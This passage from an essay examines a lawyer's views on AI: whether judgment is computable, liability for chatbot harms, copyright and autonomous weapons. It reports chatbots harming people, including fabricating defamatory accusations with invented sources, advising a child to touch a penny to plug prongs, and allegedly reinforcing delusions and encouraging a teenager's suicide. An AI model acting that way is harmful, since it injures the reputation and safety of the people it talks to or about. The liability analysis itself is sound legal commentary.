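Stevens would let a machine apply the law in what he calls "box check" cases, where someone can list all the possibilities in advance and an objective fact, such as a document or a photograph, decides between them. His example is driving without a licence. In the 2023 interview on Mind Matters News, he told Marks that DoNotPay, an app sold as a robot lawyer, leads its users through a decision tree of such questions. He thought an app like this could also help beginners organise their evidence. But he said very few cases are so simple, and gave as an example a parking ticket he got as a student.

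He had parked at a one-hour meter at UC San Diego, queued for textbooks and come back about two minutes late to find an attendant writing a ticket. He asked her to take it back. She smiled, said "Okay" and left. About three months later he received a letter saying there was a warrant for his arrest for not appearing in court. A friend showed him a section of the California Vehicle Code that made a ticket valid only if the officer had attached it to the car. In court he asked the attendant whether she remembered him or his car, and she said no to both. He then testified that she had never put the ticket on the windshield. At the time, California required proof beyond a reasonable doubt even for parking tickets, and the judge found reasonable doubt.

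Marks thought this sounded like a box-check case, since the ticket was either on the car or not. Stevens replied that the case depended on whether the judge should believe a student trying to get out of a $10 fine, which checking a box on a form could not settle.

His other example came from the case he was then briefing for the Arizona Supreme Court. According to a police report, a witness had seen an oncoming car cross the double yellow line and hit a trailer. Two years later the witness said the police had written his account down wrong, and that the trailer had drifted in front of the car. The courts said he had "recanted". Stevens, who was arguing the other side, objected that a person recants only by taking back something he said, and this witness denied ever saying it. He feared that an AI system reading the file would rely on the word and miss the difference.

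That worry is realistic, because language models often adopt the wording they are given. But human judges had already made the mistake that Stevens expected a machine to make. He had also explained the difference in a couple of sentences, which a lawyer could give to an AI system. It would still be hard to decide whether the witness or the police officer was right about what was said, and Stevens offered no way for a human to do that either.

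### Is judgment non-computable?

These cases show that some legal decisions cannot be reduced to a short checklist. Stevens drew the stronger conclusion that such decisions are "not computable", the term Marks uses in his book *Non-Computable You* (2022). In mathematics, a problem is non-computable if no program could give the right answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist. Suppose a program could always correctly predict whether any given program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs this predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

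Nobody has proved anything like this about witnesses. A single case can't be non-computable, since a program that always prints "not guilty" gets the parking ticket right. The term applies to infinite families of problems, each with a definite correct answer. Stevens also told Marks that the Arizona question was decidable but not computable, but for yes-or-no questions mathematicians use those two words to mean the same thing.

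In his examples, information is missing. He won a second parking case by testifying that the chalk mark on his tyre was in the wrong place, and he mentioned that there was no photograph. A photograph would have made it a box-check case without making anyone better at reasoning. When evidence is missing, a judge has to weigh probabilities and apply the burden of proof, and a program can do both, well or badly.

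People are not especially good at judging who is telling the truth either. Marks cited Malcolm Gladwell's *Talking to Strangers*, which describes judges who wanted to look defendants in the eye and did poorly as a result. Gladwell drew on research by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm using case records could have cut crime by New York defendants awaiting trial by up to about a quarter without jailing more of them. Predicting crime is a different task from deciding who is telling the truth, but the result is a reason to test machine judgment before ruling it out. There may still be good reasons to want a human judge, such as having someone accountable for the verdict.

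### Creativity and the Riemann hypothesis

In the same conversation Marks said that AI cannot be creative, and defined creativity as responding to a situation you haven't seen before. He has not softened this view. A talk summary in IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026) says that AI will never have emotions, creativity or understanding, and compares the limit to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with a compass and straightedge. Mathematicians have proved that impossibility, but there is no such proof about AI and creativity.

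There is now strong evidence against the claim. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had one. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). So the credit is shared, but Claude's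 part was creative by Marks's own definition. Marks could adopt a stricter definition, but it would have to be one that human mathematicians still meet.

The result also bears on patents. An invention can be patented only if it is not obvious to people skilled in the field. In *Patents and the Creativity Requirement* (Mind Matters, 2022), Marks suggested that this amounts to a test of creativity. US law applies the non-obviousness test to the invention, however it was made, so an AI system's work can pass even though the system cannot be named as the inventor.

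The proof doesn't settle whether a machine can judge witnesses, since software can check each line of a proof but nothing comparable can check whether a student is telling the truth about a parking ticket. The proof also doesn't settle whether Claude is conscious.

### "AI can never become human"

Stevens made his broadest claim in Mind Matters' *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (2025). Following Marks, he listed love, grief, hope, faith and other feelings as non-computable. Grief is not a problem with a right answer, so Turing's sense of the word doesn't apply, and Stevens must mean that computation alone cannot produce feelings. Some philosophers with no religious motive agree, and nobody has refuted them.

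His evidence came from *The Immortal Mind* (2025) by the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and the writer Denyse O'Leary, who argue that the mind is more than the brain. Some children born without most of their cerebral cortex are conscious. The surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of more than 1,100 awake patients and set off memories and emotions, but never reasoning or a choice. Some people who nearly die later report watching events from above their bodies. By contrast, Stevens said, AI stops working properly if someone removes part of it, and all its functions have identifiable locations in its hardware and software.

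He was wrong about AI on both points. Engineers often delete a large share of the connections in a neural network with little loss of performance, and researchers still struggle to find where a network stores a particular ability. The medical evidence is also weaker than he suggested. Reasoning probably needs many brain areas working together, so stimulating one spot with an electrode would be unlikely to produce it. He wrote that people revived after near-death experiences had been in "clinical brain death", but nobody recovers from brain death. Typically, these people's hearts had stopped. Researchers have placed pictures where only someone looking down from the ceiling could see them, but no patient is known to have reliably identified one.

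A few months later, Stevens replied to Louis Rosenberg on Mind Matters and gave "AI systems never improve" as an example of real denialism. Doubting that AI is conscious is different, because nobody has established that it is. But his 2025 article also said that AI systems lack creativity, a claim that has become much harder to defend since the Riemann proof. Stevens is not known to have commented on the proof.

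## Who does he think should answer for harm done by AI?

Stevens thinks the companies that make AI systems should pay for the harm those systems do, even when nobody can prove carelessness. He wants victims to enforce this in civil courts, mostly under existing law, and he distrusts regulators. He adopted this view in spring 2023, after concluding that defamation law was of little use against a chatbot.

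### The false story about Jonathan Turley

In 2023 Jonathan Turley, a George Washington University law professor and well-known commentator, discovered that ChatGPT had generated a false accusation that he sexually harassed a student. *AI and the New Frontier of Torts* (Turley, 2025) recalls that the story involved a trip to Alaska while he was on the faculty at Georgetown. He had never taught there or taken law students on such a trip, and nobody had ever accused him. The newspaper article ChatGPT cited didn't exist.

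Stevens, who edits the standard civil jury instructions for Washington, D.C., set out what Turley would have to prove there in Mind Matters' *Can Professor Turley Sue ChatGPT for Libel?* (2023):

1. The defendant published a false statement about him. Telling one other person is enough.
2. The statement was defamatory, meaning that it tended to injure him in his profession or lower the community's opinion of him.
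3. He suffered actual injury as a result.
4. The defendant knew that the statement was false, or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

The fourth requirement applies because Turley is a public figure. He would have to meet it with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the more-likely-than-not test in most civil cases. Stevens thought the first two requirements would be easy to meet. The third was less certain, because courts once presumed that such an accusation did damage but now expect a public figure to prove it. He thought the fourth would be the hardest because, in his view, ChatGPT can't know or care whether a sentence is false, and the people who built it can't foresee what it will write.

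Much of this argument wrongly focuses on the chatbot's state of mind. Stevens himself pointed out that a chatbot isn't a proper defendant, so the case depends on what people at OpenAI knew. When Marks pressed him on this in their 2023 interview on Mind Matters News, Stevens allowed that there might be a case against programmers who released software that produced defamatory lies and didn't care. Such a case would still be hard to win, because since 1968 the Supreme Court has required evidence that the publisher seriously doubted the particular statement, and knowing that chatbots make mistakes isn't enough.

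According to an analysis published by the think tank AEI, if courts accept OpenAI's defence, public figures will never win unless someone had alerted the company beforehand. The Federalist Society's *When AI Defames* adds that ignoring such an alert could count as reckless disregard. So a victim who complains, and then finds the chatbot repeating the story, has a much better case. Stevens didn't consider this in 2023. Turley is not known to have sued. He says OpenAI never contacted him, and that in 2025 ChatGPT would still give no information about him.

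### A court for chatbot complaints

Marks suggested that victims could join in a class action. Stevens replied that class actions suit people with the same injury from the same product, such as a toothbrush with a metal filing in it. A chatbot's false statements differ for each victim, so each victim would have to prove a separate falsehood and separate damage. He also doubted that the ordinary courts could handle the individual suits, which he imagined might number in the millions.

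He proposed a special court for complaints against AI systems, modelled on the courts that hear only traffic, drink-driving or landlord-tenant cases. He recognised that the main difficulty would be proof, because people without lawyers would still have to show what the chatbot wrote. He had recently watched litigants on a television court show who couldn't say when anything had happened.

The flood of cases hasn't come. In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh counted two new suits as only the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. Perhaps few victims learn what chatbots write about them, or few think it worth suing, though a cheaper court would help only with the second problem.

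### Strict liability

In May 2023 Stevens turned to strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness or intent. Marks had called for a simple law making companies responsible for what their AI does. In *Let's Apply Existing Laws to Regulate AI* (Mind Matters, 2023), Stevens argued that two existing doctrines could achieve this.

The better-known doctrine covers defective products. The injured person has to prove that a defect in design or manufacture caused the harm, or that the maker failed to warn of a risk. The other doctrine covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as running a toxic waste plant next to houses. Stevens gave three tests for such an activity: it is uncommon, it creates a serious and foreseeable risk of physical harm to people who gain nothing from it, and it can hurt them even if everyone acts reasonably.

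His reasons for applying strict liability to AI are the usual ones for food and medicines. Makers know more about the product than buyers do, and they can test it, give warnings and buy insurance. He overstated when he wrote that only the programmers know how their systems work. Often they don't know either, but that strengthens his case. Amazon's Alexa, for example, reportedly told a ten-year-old to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a plug. If the engineers can't explain such an answer, a parent has little hope of proving they were careless.

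The comparison with a waste plant is weak. Using a chatbot is now an ordinary activity, like driving, which courts don't treat as abnormally dangerous even though only a few companies make cars. Many of the people chatbots harm also use them and get some benefit from them.

Product liability is more promising, but courts have mostly applied it to physical goods. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that even Amazon was held strictly liable for distributing goods, such as a laptop battery that exploded, and not for its software. An article in Lawfare argues that AI should count as a product because it can do harm on such a large scale. Another problem is that the harm comes from words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that product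 liability didn't cover the ideas in a book, partly out of concern for free speech.

Strict liability, Stevens's alternative, would not help Turley either, although Stevens started from his case. It might help a child injured by an electric shock, but in 1974 the Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. The Constitution also places an extra burden on public figures who sue for defamation. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to prove a neural network defective, but still opposes strict liability for every kind of AI harm.

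Stevens was wary of using criminal law against programmers. He admitted that prosecution would be faster and would cost victims nothing, but he thought rounding up programmers over chatbot messages seemed "a tad authoritarian".

### Harmful advice and Gilson's objection

Soon afterwards, in the interview with Marks, Stevens also proposed a carefully drafted statute, preferably passed by the states, that would make a company liable if someone relied on information from its AI system and was harmed as a result. He compared it to the law of fraud, which also penalises people for what they do with words. But proving fraud normally requires showing that someone knew a statement was false, and he was trying to avoid the need for that kind of proof. He left open whether victims should get money, an injunction or something else.

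Tom Gilson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Artificial Wisdom* (2023), had already asked who would decide what counts as harm. He was replying to *AI Legal Theories* (2023), the first version of Stevens's article on strict liability, on the Christian site The Stream. Gilson thought most readers would see harm in a chatbot that encouraged a 13-year-old girl to sleep with a 31-year-old man. He expected far less agreement about advice on sex between two teenagers, or about a story on gender identity for small children. He warned that once the law defined moral harm, people could be sued just for stating an opinion.

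Stevens mostly accepted the objection. He told Marks that government can do little once people lose their moral compass, citing people who copied music from the internet without thinking of it as theft. He then proposed his statute without saying how it would define harm.

Gilson's own article suggests a better answer, which is a statute limited to death and physical injury. He contrasted moral harm with a toy that chokes a toddler, where everyone knows what harm means and a doctor can explain it in court. Such a statute would cover Alexa's advice about the penny but not the moral disputes. It would also leave out some of the conversations with children that had alarmed Stevens and Marks.

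### Libel suits since 2023

A Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about guns, and ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement. Walters sued and lost. He couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault, even by the lower standard of negligence, and he had no recoverable damages. The court also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen repeated warnings.

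Stevens had been right about fault and had seen that damages could be a problem. But he had expected it to be easy to show that such a statement was defamatory, and Walters failed on that too, largely because Riehl, the only reader, worked out that the story was false. Tedone doubts that courts can keep assuming so much scepticism as people come to trust chatbots more. Later in 2025, in *Case Study: How Not to Sue AI for Libel*, Stevens said he favoured modernising defamation law to deal with the injuries chatbots can cause.

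The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its chatbots had called him a child rapist, among other things, and had invented news articles as sources. Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It asked who had typed the questions and whether Starbuck had elicited some of the answers himself. It also argued that readers know chatbots make things up, and that Starbuck had identified no actual damage. Stevens mocked these arguments as a "Your fault for asking!" defence in *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (Mind Matters, 2025).

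Stevens was too quick to dismiss the question of who was prompting the chatbot. People generally can't sue over a false statement that they deliberately invited, so Google may have a defence for some of the answers, though not for those given to strangers. Stevens also repeated the complaint's claim that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck, even though the figure came from Google's chatbot and he ended the same article by calling chatbots "confirmed lying machines".

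Stevens's view in 2023 that everyday defamation law offers "little recourse" now looks somewhat too pessimistic. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed on July 24, 2026, saying that ordinary defamation precedents were enough for this early stage. Starbuck's claims for emotional distress can also go ahead, according to WFMD's *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (2026), though he still has to prove his case. A Munich court went further and held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) explains that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words.

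### A teenager's suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In *How To Sue A Chatbot For Causing Suicide* (Mind Matters, 2024), Stevens listed her main claims, which included strict liability for a defective design and for failing to warn, negligence, unfair trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. He was pleased to see existing law applied to an unprecedented situation, but predicted only that the judge might allow all, some or none of the claims. He also stated as fact that the chatbot had urged Sewell to kill himself, which Garcia still had to prove, and said the lawsuit was in Georgia when it was in Florida.

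In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She allowed the product liability claims where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas it expressed. The ruling helps Stevens's product theory but hurts his proposed statute on harmful advice, which would target what a chatbot tells people. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Downing, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, expects more confidential settlements in such cases, which would compensate families but leave the law unclear.

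More suits have followed. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Dark Side of AI*. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists seven other suits from the two advocacy groups that drafted Garcia's complaint.

California has also passed a law somewhat like the one Stevens proposed. It requires chatbot providers to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that companies will respond to any hint of distress by repeating crisis-line numbers or ending the conversation. That could hurt people who have nobody else to talk to. Stevens expected liability to make programmers more careful, but they may only learn to avoid lawsuits.

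### The states against OpenAI

Stevens had framed enforcement as a choice between victims who sue and police who make arrests. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia took another route by suing OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the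 whole industry.

The suits rely on existing law in state courts, as Stevens prefers. They also avoid his objection to class actions, because a state can challenge how a company sold its product to everyone without proving each user's injury. But according to Xinhua, some of the demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, and a judge who granted those demands would be regulating AI in advance.

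### Copyright

Stevens is less sure who should win when artists and authors accuse AI companies of copying. In the Warhol case, the photographer Lynn Goldsmith had licensed a picture of Prince for a single use, and Andy Warhol made 16 versions of it. The Supreme Court ruled against the Warhol Foundation on one of the four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Marks thought this would help artists suing AI companies, but Stevens thought the ruling was too narrow to give much guidance. It was even narrower than he suggested, since the Court ruled only on the licensing of one image to a magazine in 2016.

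He saw both sides of the dispute about training AI on copyrighted work. He said an AI company that reads public material isn't obviously copying it, any more than he would infringe copyright by writing about Dostoevsky. The example is weak, since Dostoevsky's copyright expired long ago. But he also thought that owners who can't charge for large-scale use may put their work behind paywalls. He wanted courts or legislatures to define the property rights so that companies could buy licences.

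In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic's collection of pirated copies was not. Stevens wrote that the piracy "sank Anthropic on a fundamental point". The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' class action. Their claims were similar enough to handle together, unlike the libel claims Stevens had discussed with Marks.

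### Distrust of central control

Stevens would generally rather have courts deal with harm afterwards than have experts or officials decide in advance what AI may do. He accepted that the 23 Asilomar principles might serve a worthy cause "to a certain extent", but saw them as vague aspirations to guide a "top-down control regime". The principles have no legal force, and two are close to his own views. One gives the designers and builders of AI a responsibility for its moral implications, and the other opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

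He is also suspicious of warnings about extinction. In May 2023 USA Today used the words "the end of the world as we know it" in the headline of a report that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton feared AI might take over. In *Panic Propaganda Pushes Surrender to AI-Enhanced Power*, on Mind Matters, Stevens pointed out that the report said only that this could happen "someday". He argued that hype about AI makes people more vulnerable to it. His criticism of the headline is fair, but it doesn't show that Hinton was wrong, because people can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. In a later article about the book *Soulless Intelligence*, Stevens himself called it a "life-and-death challenge" to ensure that AI systems never "take over".

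In a 2025 article about AI agents that talk to each other in a sound code called Gibberlink, he argued that aligning AI with human intentions would "confer no protection because some human intentions are themselves malign". He is right that an obedient AI system is dangerous in the hands of a murderer. But alignment can protect people from harm that nobody intends, and developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. His liability scheme has a similar gap, because he would hold programmers responsible for criminal misuse only if they had built the system to facilitate crimes.

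### Autonomous weapons

Stevens is much more alarmed in his articles on weapons than in his reply to Hinton's warning. In late 2024, he warned that killer robot dogs were "one manufacturing cycle away", because Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot lacked only a gun, which someone could fit privately. In 2025, he wrote that Anduril, Palmer Luckey's arms company, could let any well-funded group have autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons would always try to complete their mission, and that people must expect the software to go wrong in unusual situations.

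Lawsuits are a poor remedy here. Terrorists don't pay damages, and American courts generally won't hear claims over what the military does in combat. Stevens knows this kind of problem well. His book *Dial 911 and Die* is about victims who couldn't sue the governments that had failed to protect them. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to stop a company from risking a disaster far larger than it could pay for, and there may not even be a human in charge to deter. Claims Journal notes that in July 2026 Delaware officials unveiled a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, which would be hard to reconcile with Stevens's denial that machines can hold rights.

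These are the strongest reasons for some regulation in advance, such as limits on who may buy autonomous weapons and tests before anyone uses them. Stevens's own comparison with medicines also supports this. American drug companies need government approval to sell a new drug, and patients can often still sue if it injures them, so a country can have both regulation and liability.

He has reason to worry that officials will abuse such powers, especially over speech. In 2024 he welcomed a court ruling against a California law on political deepfakes. But a rule about who may own an armed robot dog wouldn't restrict speech, and he is not known to have proposed one.
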